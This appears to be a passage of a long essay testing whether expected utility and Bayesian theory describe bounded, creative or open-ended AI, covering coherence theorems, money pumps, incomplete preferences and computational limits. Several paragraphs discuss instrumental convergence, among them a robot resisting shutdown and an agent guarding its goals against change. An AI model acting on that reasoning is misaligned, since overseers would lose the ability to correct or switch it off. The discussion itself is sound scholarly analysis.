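# Can Bayesian and Utility Theory Describe a Bounded, Creative or Open-Ended Agent? The Limits of Formal Rationality as a Model of AI

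## Expected utility, Bayesian belief and the claim that they describe advanced AI

Under expected utility theory, an agent (a person, company or machine that acts on what it believes and wants) that is uncertain about the results of its actions should pick the action whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by their probability. The theory is usually combined with Bayesian probability theory, which covers how confident the agent should be in each possibility and how much to change that confidence given new evidence. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed the combined model during the twentieth century, mostly with human choices in mind. Since the 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have also used it to predict how machines that don't exist yet will behave. They think a sufficiently capable AI, whatever its design, will end up acting much like the agent in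 the theory.

Critics think the model leaves out too much. Real minds have limited time to calculate, think of possibilities nobody had considered, and change their minds about what they want. Whether this weakens the case about AI depends on what the model is supposed to do, so it helps to describe the model first.

### The model, with an egg

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The credences an agent holds before it sees a given piece of evidence are its *prior*, and the set of possibilities to which it assigns credences is its *hypothesis space*. Bayes' rule fixes how evidence should change them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

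P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The new credence in H is the old one, multiplied by how probable the evidence was if H is true and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. So credence in H rises when something happens that was likely if H is true and unlikely otherwise.

The agent's wants go into a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents its preferences. The *expected utility* of an action A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

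EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The agent takes the action with the highest sum.

Leonard Savage was the American statistician who gave the theory its best-known form. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he imagined a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. Testing the egg in the saucer leaves a saucer to wash. Savage described the outcomes in words, and the numbers here are made up.

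| Act | Utility if egg is good | Utility if egg is rotten | Expected utility, 5% credence in "rotten" | Expected utility, 25% credence in "rotten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Throw away | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

A cook who gives "rotten" a credence of 5% should skip the saucer. Now suppose the cook puts the egg in water and it floats. If 95% of rotten eggs and 15% of good ones float (made-up figures again), Bayes' rule raises the credence to 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) = 0.25, and the saucer becomes the best choice. At 5%, inspecting the egg would raise the cook's expected utility by 0.4, from 9.5 to 9.9, before subtracting 1 for the washing-up. Once the egg has floated, the gain before that subtraction is about 1.9.

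*What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, by Bruinsma, Foong and Turner of the Cambridge Machine Learning Group, divides this procedure into modelling, inference and decision. All the cook's calculations belong to inference and decision. The modelling happened earlier, when somebody decided that the egg was either good or rotten and left out other possibilities, such as its being hard-boiled. This choice affects the method's guarantees. Under Doob's consistency theorem, one of the guarantees Bruinsma and colleagues list, credences very often converge on the truth as data accumulate, but the theorem assumes that the data came from one of the possibilities in the model.

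### Where the utilities come from

The nineteenth-century utilitarians took utility to be pleasure or happiness, while decision theorists today mostly treat it only as a measure of preference. But a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and a walker prefers being dry without an umbrella to being dry with one, and likes getting wet least. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The theory therefore needs a way to measure the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

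In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern measured them with lotteries. Take someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015)). If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a scale like this fits all of an agent's preferences among lotteries if, and only if, the preferences obey four axioms:

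- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, this doesn't reverse when both come bundled with the same chance of some third thing.

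The literature calls preferences and credences *coherent* when the preferences satisfy axioms like these and the credences satisfy the axioms of probability. The result is a *representation theorem*, a proof that one can describe any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms as maximising expected utility. The theorem derives numerical utilities from preferences and does not require the agent to have these numbers beforehand, or at all. The numbers are also partly conventional, since stretching the scale or moving its zero point changes no choice.

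Each of the axioms can be disputed. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10, which would violate continuity, but the same people cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing a road carries a small risk of death. Completeness looks harder to defend when the options are very different, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

### What Savage added, and his warning

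Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit isn't given probabilities for the weather. Savage therefore didn't assume any. His theory starts with states of the world, which the agent can't control, and outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Savage derived both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities from preferences among acts that obey his axioms.

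The agent's probabilities are derived from its preferences between bets. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely, and one of the axioms requires that this choice not depend on the prize. With enough such comparisons, and events that divide finely enough, these preferences determine exact numerical credences. But this demands a lot of the agent, which must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including the "act" that ends in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

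Savage considered two complaints about his omelet example. First, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils the rest, in which case the table needs four states instead of two. Second, one decision may lead to another, since a ruined omelet raises the question of what to have for breakfast. The acts should then be whole plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is ruined. Both repairs work, but they make the table bigger. If the cook kept extending it to the end, only one decision would remain, the choice of a policy covering every contingency for the rest of life. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

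Savage's answer was to apply the theory to *small worlds*, decision problems whose states, options and outcomes are all listed in advance. In a *large world*, no such list exists. Savage illustrated the contrast with two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the second to define a large world as one containing bridges that nobody can cross in advance. Savage admitted that he could give no criteria for how an agent should select a small world from a large one, and suspected that it depended on judgement and experience.

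Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. The year afloat has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has a utility of 100. Living on the boat therefore has the higher expected utility, 110 against 100. But a decision table with only these outcomes omits money, which also matters, and there is no end to the considerations that could be added. Thoma reports a proposal by the philosopher James Joyce that an agent may rely on the small table to the extent that it has good reason to believe the full one would give the same answer. This seems right but incomplete, because an agent needs some idea of what is in the full table before it can have such a reason, and the expected utility formula doesn't provide that idea.

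### Three claims and a weaker one

People use this model to make at least three different claims, and much of the argument about AI arises because people switch between these claims without saying so.

The descriptive claim is that the model describes how a mind works. Its founders were lukewarm about this. Savage allowed that one could read his postulates as an empirical theory of people's behaviour, but a "crude and shallow" one. In *Psychological Probabilities*, a set of notes, he recorded that von Neumann often insisted that the psychological assumptions were naive, so one should expect the theory to fail in many settings.

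The normative claim is that the model sets the standard a mind should meet. This was the use Savage cared about. He compared his postulates to the rules of logic, which people also break, and wanted to use them to check his own decisions for consistency. On this reading, a person who violates the axioms has made a mistake, and the violation doesn't count against the theory. Thoma points out that expected utility could be the right test of a good decision but a bad method for reaching one, if people who try to calculate it do worse than people who follow simple rules of thumb.

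The predictive claim is bolder, and it is the only one specific to AI. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of it in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will converge on the same design through learning and self-improvement. His argument begins with an agent that has circular preferences. It can waste resources by repeatedly switching between the same options, and others can exploit it with a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Markets and natural selection work against such weaknesses only while a competitor is exploiting them. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for and remove all its possible weaknesses. Omohundro concluded that, in the limit, it would maximise expected utility and update its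 beliefs by Bayes' rule.

In Omohundro's argument, the machine has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and how many resources that would take is a large question. Omohundro also assumes a system that is already trying to accomplish some goal. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes more modestly that these arguments don't show that advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed, only that there will be some pressure in that direction.

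Defenders of the predictive claim often fall back on an "as if" reading, on which only behaviour has to fit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as he can. If he succeeds, his choices look as if he put a consistent price on a life, leaving aside options too expensive for the remaining budget. He may accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option above $600,000, with none in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 would then both fit his behaviour. Robert need not have any price in mind, and he might find the idea of one repugnant.

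The essay applies the same idea to machines. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so an advanced AI will fall short of it. But if humans can't spot where it falls short, it will look coherent to them, and they may as well model it that way. This claim depends on how the machine's abilities compare with its observers', not on the machine alone.

Defining preference by behaviour makes the theory easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. If preferring an option just means choosing it, every agent satisfies completeness, because an agent that faces a choice always ends up doing something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and on that view a reasonable agent might fail to satisfy completeness. Transitivity can also become trivial. Thoma describes the worry that any cycle of preferences can be removed by describing the outcomes more finely, so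 that "an apple when the alternative was a pear" and "an apple when the alternative was a plum" count as different outcomes. An "as if" claim has content only when something limits such redescription.

### Bounded, creative, open-ended

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) covers four well-known objections to the formula itself: infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Each has led to rival theories. The objections that matter most for AI concern the formula's inputs.

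A *bounded agent* has limited time, memory and computation, as every physical agent does. Someone with twelve errands can do them in 479,001,600 different orders, and checking one order a second would take fifteen years. Even if they know every street in town and need no more facts about the world, they may not know which order is quickest. The model doesn't account for this difficulty because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Savage made the same point about logic, noting that anyone who believed all the consequences of the axioms of mathematics could give the ten-thousandth digit of pi.

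The creative challenge is that Bayes' rule doesn't generate new hypotheses. Suppose a man's houseplant is dying because the cleaner has been emptying the mop bucket into the pot, but he suspects only too much water, too little light or insects. Whatever he observes, Bayes' rule will shift his credence among those three, and the total will stay at 1. This is *misspecification*, where the truth lies outside the agent's hypothesis space, and he can't fix it by updating; he has to think of the mop bucket. One response is to include every hypothesis from the start, as the idealised agent AIXI does with every computable one. Critics answer that thinking up an explanation is a different activity from weighing the explanations one already has.

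Expected utility is also hard to apply when an agent's goals change. Suppose a girl takes piano lessons because her parents have promised her a bicycle. Twenty years later she has turned down better-paid work in order to play, and she cares most about a way of phrasing Schubert that she couldn't have wanted as a child, because she couldn't have heard it. Calculating the expected utility of those first lessons requires a utility for the life they led to, and it is unclear whether the child's preferences or the adult's should provide it. A defender of the model can reply that she had some deeper, fixed preference all along and merely discovered what satisfied it. That may be true of her, but if it is true of everyone by definition, it explains nothing. AI researchers also use *open-endedness* in a narrower sense, to mean the continued production of things that are new to an observer and that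 the observer can learn from. A system could be open-ended in this sense without ever revising a goal.

### Means, ends and Bostrom's two theses

Expected utility theory is mainly a theory of *instrumental rationality*, which is skill in choosing means to given ends. It has very little to do with whether the ends are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his intention is perfectly consistent with his desire and his belief. Whether he has any reason to press it is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about whether ends can be rationally assessed at all.

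In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set that disagreement aside by using "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis is about which minds are possible in principle, and Bostrom added that it doesn't make it easy in practice to give a machine the goal one wants. Because the thesis uses this narrow sense of intelligence, a philosopher who thinks a fully rational being would recognize that counting sand is pointless can accept it without contradiction.

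*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom argued that an agent would also have reason to protect its present final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He allowed exceptions. An agent might alter its goals so that others can trust its promises, or it might already want to become more compassionate. He also observed that humans often seem happy to let their values drift. The pianist differs most from the model on this point, because an agent of the kind Bostrom described would, by default, have tried to avoid acquiring the love of Schubert.

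Neither thesis needs all the axioms. A machine that pursued its goals reasonably competently would have a reason to stay switched on even if its preferences were incomplete. So refuting the exact model may not remove the worry about such machines.

### What the evidence can show

A theorem about consistent choice is certain, but only for agents, human or machine, that meet its conditions. It can support the normative claim by showing what an agent risks when it breaks an axiom. A prediction about AI needs a further premise about what training, competition or self-modification does to real systems, which no theorem about preferences provides. Similarly, results on computation can show that no feasible procedure meets the standard in every case, but they don't show how close a machine might come in the cases it encounters.

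Philosophical arguments are most useful for evaluating expected utility and Bayesian belief as standards of rationality. A convincing example of a sensible agent that violates an axiom would count against the normative claim, even without an experiment. Some of these arguments also include empirical claims about what machines can never do, which a working machine could refute.

Experiments on people test the descriptive claim only for humans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they don't settle how people ought to choose. They still bear on the argument about AI because humans have general intelligence. If humans persistently violate the axioms, general intelligence can't require obeying them, though minds much more capable than ours might still be different.

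Experiments on AI models are more relevant to the predictive claim, especially those that compare weaker models with stronger ones to see whether coherence rises. Such comparisons are about as close as anyone can get to testing the claim directly, though a trend across today's models may not continue. A record of a model's choices can also show only that it behaves "as if" it had credences and utilities. To show that it has something like them inside, researchers have to examine its internals.

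A single new proof or invention by a machine refutes the claim that machines can't produce one. But it is weak evidence about whether the machine used anything like Bayesian updating, and when humans posed the problem, it doesn't show that the machine would have judged the problem worth solving.

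## What theorems on consistent choice prove about an agent

Omohundro's talk contained an early version of what people now call the *coherence argument*, which Yudkowsky and others went on to develop. The argument relies on the idea of a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another one that is better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. With that in hand, there are two premises and a conclusion:

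1. An agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximiser.

Writers usually add that such a maximiser will pursue its goals hard, gather resources and resist shutdown. A large part of the argument's appeal is that premise 1 sounds like a mathematical theorem. If it is one, people can know something important about future machines without knowing how anyone will build them.

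### Paying to go round in circles

The argument works best against preferences that form a cycle. AI Impacts gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it starts with an apple and £1, and will pay 10p to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers it a quince for the apple, then a pear for the quince, then the original apple for the pear, charging 10p each time. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with the same apple and 70p. After nine swaps, it has the apple and 10p. The trader never lies and needs no information that the agent lacks.

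No utility function over the three fruits fits these preferences. It would need u(apple) > u(pear) > u(quince) > u(apple), so the apple's utility would have to be greater than itself.

A similar trick works on credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain. They think 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and collect £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

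### Options the agent can't rank

Completeness is harder to defend this way. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves call it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that includes this axiom is appropriate, as *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the usual defence is that people do make choices in the end. That defence works only if preferring an option just means choosing it.

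The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a test for telling indifference from the lack of any ranking. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten £1 coins, adding a coin to one pot will make them prefer it. But someone undecided between a Fabergé egg and the return of their long-lost wedding album may stay undecided when a pound is added to the egg. If so, they were not indifferent, and Thornley says they have a *preferential gap*. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists some ordinary causes of gaps, including unclear options, lack of time and the amount of computation needed, all of which a bounded agent would face.

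Savage tried to avoid the problem by using the relation "is not preferred to", which always holds between two options in at least one direction. This makes completeness easy to satisfy, but transitivity can then fail. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus one pound A⁻. A is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A⁻, so transitivity would require that A is not preferred to A⁻, but it is.

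These three options also make a money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The agent starts with the egg (A). It has no preference between the egg and the album (B), so it may swap the egg for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a pound (A⁻), so it may then swap the album for those. It now has the egg it started with and a pound less. This can happen even if the agent knew from the start that both offers were coming.

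But this pump is weaker than the one with the fruit. The fruit trader's victim wants every swap, whereas the owner of the egg merely has no objection. So the owner can adopt the rule *never take anything worse than an option you have already turned down*. Swapping the egg for the album means turning down A, so the rule then forbids taking A⁻, which is worse than A. The agent keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than the egg it started with.

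The rule cannot make an agent with transitive preferences pass up an option for one it likes less. Suppose the rule forbids option B because the agent earlier turned down a better option, A. If the agent likes C less than B, it also likes C less than A, so the rule forbids C too. The agent could get stuck only if every remaining option were worse than something it had refused. An agent that knew which trades were coming, and could work out what it would do later, would never have put itself in that position.

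The rule does require the agent to remember what it has refused. Gaps in preferences also create a problem unrelated to money pumps. Suppose a shopper wants more apples and more oranges but can't weigh one fruit against the other. A coin flip between three apples and three oranges gives 1.5 of each on average, so a standard way of extending incomplete preferences to gambles ranks the flip above one apple and one orange for certain. Yet the shopper doesn't prefer either prize to the certain option, since each prize has none of one fruit. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this principle and independence.

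That result seems to be a bigger problem for incomplete preferences than the egg example, because remembering past refusals doesn't resolve it. But it's a conflict between two attractive principles, not a sure loss, so it doesn't support premise 1.

### What the cited theorems establish

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) examined the results people cite for premise 1 and found that none implies it.

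| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short of premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Expected utility fits an agent's preferences if and only if they obey the four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar representations, from other sets of axioms | They don't mention dominated strategies either |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent is open to sure loss if its credences break the probability axioms, or if it updates by some rule other than Bayes' | They constrain credences and not preferences |
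| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It doesn't cover preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probabilities, with none of them zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes much of what the coherence argument is meant to prove. Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who tried to derive the axioms from an absence of vulnerabilities and treated preferences without cycles as though they ranked every option. The egg owner is a counterexample, with preferences that have no cycles but leave some options unranked.

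The philosopher Johan Gustafsson made a more careful attempt in a 2022 book of money-pump arguments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then uses it to argue for the other axioms. So if the egg owner's rule blocks the pump for completeness, the later arguments lose a premise they need. The money-pump arguments aren't theorems in any case, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent behaves, including that it doesn't follow a rule like the egg owner's.

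Yudkowsky replied that completeness was easy to add. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and the agent would have no grounds to object. But the egg owner does have grounds, because it remembers turning down the egg. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the error harmless because adding "if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive" repairs the claim. Thornley seems right to answer that the argument was supposed to settle whether advanced AI will have such preferences.

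The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Thornley accepts that AI trained in the standard way might maximise expected utility, and that AI that doesn't could still be dangerous.

### Would an advanced AI bother?

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), examined both premises and asked whether the conclusion would be useful if true. On premise 1, Bales looked at continuity. An agent violates continuity if it likes A best, then B, then C, and refuses to risk C at any odds. It will pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. This may be foolish, but each penny buys a lower risk of C, so there is no sure loss. Bales found no money pump for continuity in the literature.

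Bales's case against premise 2 is more practical. Company boards face harsh competition, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice's ranking of three plans, best first, is Z, X, Y, while Bob's is X, Y, Z and Carol's is Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Firms still vote this way, presumably because the cycles rarely cost them much. The comparison has limits, since an AI might be able to rewrite its own preferences, while a board can't rewrite its members'.

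An AI also gains less from perfect coherence than one might expect. To exploit a cycle in its preferences, somebody has to know about the cycle, want to exploit it and have the right goods to trade. Anyone that determined could instead use fraud or threats, which also work on expected utility maximisers.

Becoming coherent takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets, and full coherence may need more computation than any machine has. There is also a less obvious drawback when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it removes the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to move from C to A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

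Bales concluded that advanced AI probably won't satisfy all the axioms, but that developers, competition and AI systems themselves may push AI towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations it meets often or where others are likely to exploit it. The model can keep the continuity axiom as a simplification. Bales would use this model alongside others, such as game theory and informal ideas about goals.

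### The twitching robot

Even if the coherence argument worked, its conclusion might be empty, because every agent maximises some utility function. Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2018). For any agent, let h be the history of what it has observed and done so far, and let the utility U(h, a) equal 1 if a is the action the agent would take after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible utility at every step.

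In Shah's example, a random number generator controls a robot's motors, and the robot does nothing but twitch. A utility function that gives 1 to each twitch at the moment it happens, and 0 to anything else, describes the robot perfectly. If the robot breaks down on Tuesday, its behaviour maximises a function that gives 1 to breaking down on Tuesday. The robot is perfectly coherent, but it has no interest in resources, its own survival or human beings.

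The kind of redescription Thoma discusses also removes the fruit cycle. An agent that wants a quince now, a pear in a minute and an apple a minute after that has lost nothing by spending 30p.

Shah's argument is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with incomplete preferences can't be an expected utility maximiser, because Thornley is concerned with preferences over outcomes such as eggs and albums. Shah's function assigns utilities to entire histories, including the agent's own actions, and only has to match what the agent does. No utility function over outcomes captures the gap in the egg owner's preferences, but some function over histories fits every choice the owner makes.

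A defender therefore needs to restrict what the utilities can depend on. Restricting them to money or energy would work, since an agent that goes in circles wastes both. Training might supply the restriction. If developers grade an AI on its results, they will tend to select against one that wastes resources going in circles, even if some strange preference over histories could make that behavior consistent. This is a good reply, but it's a claim about how people train AI that doesn't follow from the axioms.

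*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests another way to exclude the robot, which is to compare two programs that predict its behavior. One prints "it twitches again" repeatedly. The other models the world, works out the consequences of possible twitches and selects those with the highest utility. The second program is longer and predicts no better. On this view, a system is goal-directed when describing it as having a goal makes the prediction shorter or more accurate. That seems to capture what people mean when they say a chess program wants to win, though it makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also broadly agreed with Shah but found the issue more complicated. Ngo later lost confidence in the essay's two definitions of coherence but not in its general direction.

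### Committees and contracts

*Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, compares an agent with preferential gaps to a committee rather than a single maximiser. All the committee's members must agree to any change. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can pump it for money, because it never accepts a trade that makes any member worse off. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. If the number of options is finite, so is the number of members it needs.

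Wentworth had financial markets in mind. They are among the hardest human-made systems to exploit, yet a market generally has no utility function of its own. Which trades happen depends on how wealth is divided among the traders, and the traders won't agree to redivide it.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, after the AI researcher Nate Soares objected that committee members can sign contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell imagine John and David sharing a pizza. They receive random offers to replace it, and either can veto a swap.

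| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. Suppose John promises to allow the first swap and David promises to allow the second. When both swaps happen, John loses 1 and then gains 2, while David gains 2 and then loses 1, so each ends up 1 better off.

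If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, the deal could be bad for John or David. Wentworth and Lorell fix this with a lottery that decides whether each promise takes effect. They set the odds so that anchovy turns up as often as before, and the only overall change is less mushroom and more pepperoni. With both promises in force, the committee ranks every topping and acts as a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences. They offer the argument as a sketch, and it assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely.

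Thornley answered in the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?* that the committee loses out only because its members veto without looking ahead. An agent that foresaw the pepperoni offer would accept the anchovy first, and could do so without completing its preferences. If it couldn't foresee the offer, it wouldn't know what it had missed and would have no reason to change. Wentworth replied that real agents often plan ahead without knowing which trades they will get. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain future trade as a gamble. Suppose the anchovy has a 50% chance of being followed by an offer of pepperoni, which the agent plans to accept. With the utilities above, taking the anchovy is then worth 2 to John, the same as keeping the mushroom, and 2.5 to David, for whom keeping the mushroom is worth 1. The agent can therefore take the anchovy without ranking it against mushroom in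 general.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proved theorems that support this side of the dispute. Under Petersen's rule, an agent compares whole plans and avoids any plan that is worse than another it could have chosen. An agent that follows the rule and reasons backwards from later choices to earlier ones never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Petersen also proved that when unexpected new options appear, the agent may start to behave as if some of the gaps in its preferences had closed, but never all of them.

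Wentworth objected that such an agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Whether the agent has kept the gap in its preferences depends on what the gap is for. The question matters for proposals to use incomplete preferences to keep AI willing to be shut down, because the main concern there is what the AI does after choosing its plan.

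Thornley and Petersen have the stronger argument on whether gaps make an agent exploitable, but an agent that isn't exploitable might still lose its gaps. Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to preserve a gap, because filling it won't make the agent do anything it now considers worse. Developers may also remove gaps without meaning to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare options to produce AI training data generally have to prefer one and can't answer that the two are incomparable. An AI trained to match those answers would learn from data in which the gaps never appear.

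### Pressure towards coherence

Some defenders of expected utility accept most of these criticisms but think they miss the point. They read the coherence argument as showing how to model an AI that already has goals, not as showing that an AI will have them. Such AI is worth studying because people want machines that achieve things and worry about machines that achieve the wrong things. Shah agrees that the argument works if we assume that the agent cares about something reasonably simple. That assumption needs separate support, which has to come from facts about AI development.

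Others object to judging expected utility theory one axiom at a time. They argue that control theory, learning theory and game theory all use it heavily, and that the success of these fields is evidence that it captures something important about pursuing a goal. They think a serious critic should show where that work fails and offer a better replacement. This is a fair defence of expected utility as a research tool, but it is less help in predicting how a particular machine will behave, because a tool can be useful in many fields without describing every capable agent.

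AI Impacts expects agents to face pressure towards coherence, and *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends this view at more length. The pressure changes an agent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, expects losses large enough to care about, sees them as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Any of these conditions could fail. For example, a cycle spread across thousands of preferences might be very hard to find.

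If the pressure does have an effect, AI Impacts expects it to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. To resolve the inconsistency, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It's unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin or twitch in some exact sequence, though either desire would be coherent too. An agent with settled values also wastes less effort, much as a company does better with one chief executive than with three who take turns reversing each other's decisions. This argument is plausible, and it's about as good a reply as there is to Shah's example of the robot, since few processes that remove inconsistencies would produce such a robot. But AI Impacts doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is, and concedes that it may often be too weak to matter.

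### What the theorems leave standing

If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can avoid dominated policies only by maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. If its credences break the probability axioms, some set of bets it would accept will lose it money whatever happens. Both results matter to anyone designing a machine to trade or gamble.

To test how much these results can contribute to the case that AI is dangerous, Shah imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. The axioms about gambles barely apply there, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires little more than that the AI rank outcomes consistently, preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. If a superintelligent AI would be dangerous in our world, it would presumably be dangerous in that one too. But nobody would infer from consistent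 ranking alone that a machine is going to seize power. The danger would have to come from which outcomes the AI ranks highly, and the axioms allow any ranking.

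## What results on computation say about a bounded reasoner

In Shah's imaginary world without chance, the AI has perfect predictions without having to compute them. A real machine has to compute its predictions, and computer scientists have studied for decades how much computation that takes. Their results show that no physical agent could follow Bayes' rule exactly in every case. They show much less about how well an agent could do by approximating it.

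### Why exact updating takes too long

Suppose a doctor tracks n yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether the patient smokes, has a fever or has pneumonia. The most direct way to represent credences about them is a table that gives a probability to every combination. Two facts have four combinations, and each further fact doubles the number, so the table has 2ⁿ entries. For 30 facts that is about a billion entries, which a laptop can store. For 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast can process a table with only about ten more facts in the same time.

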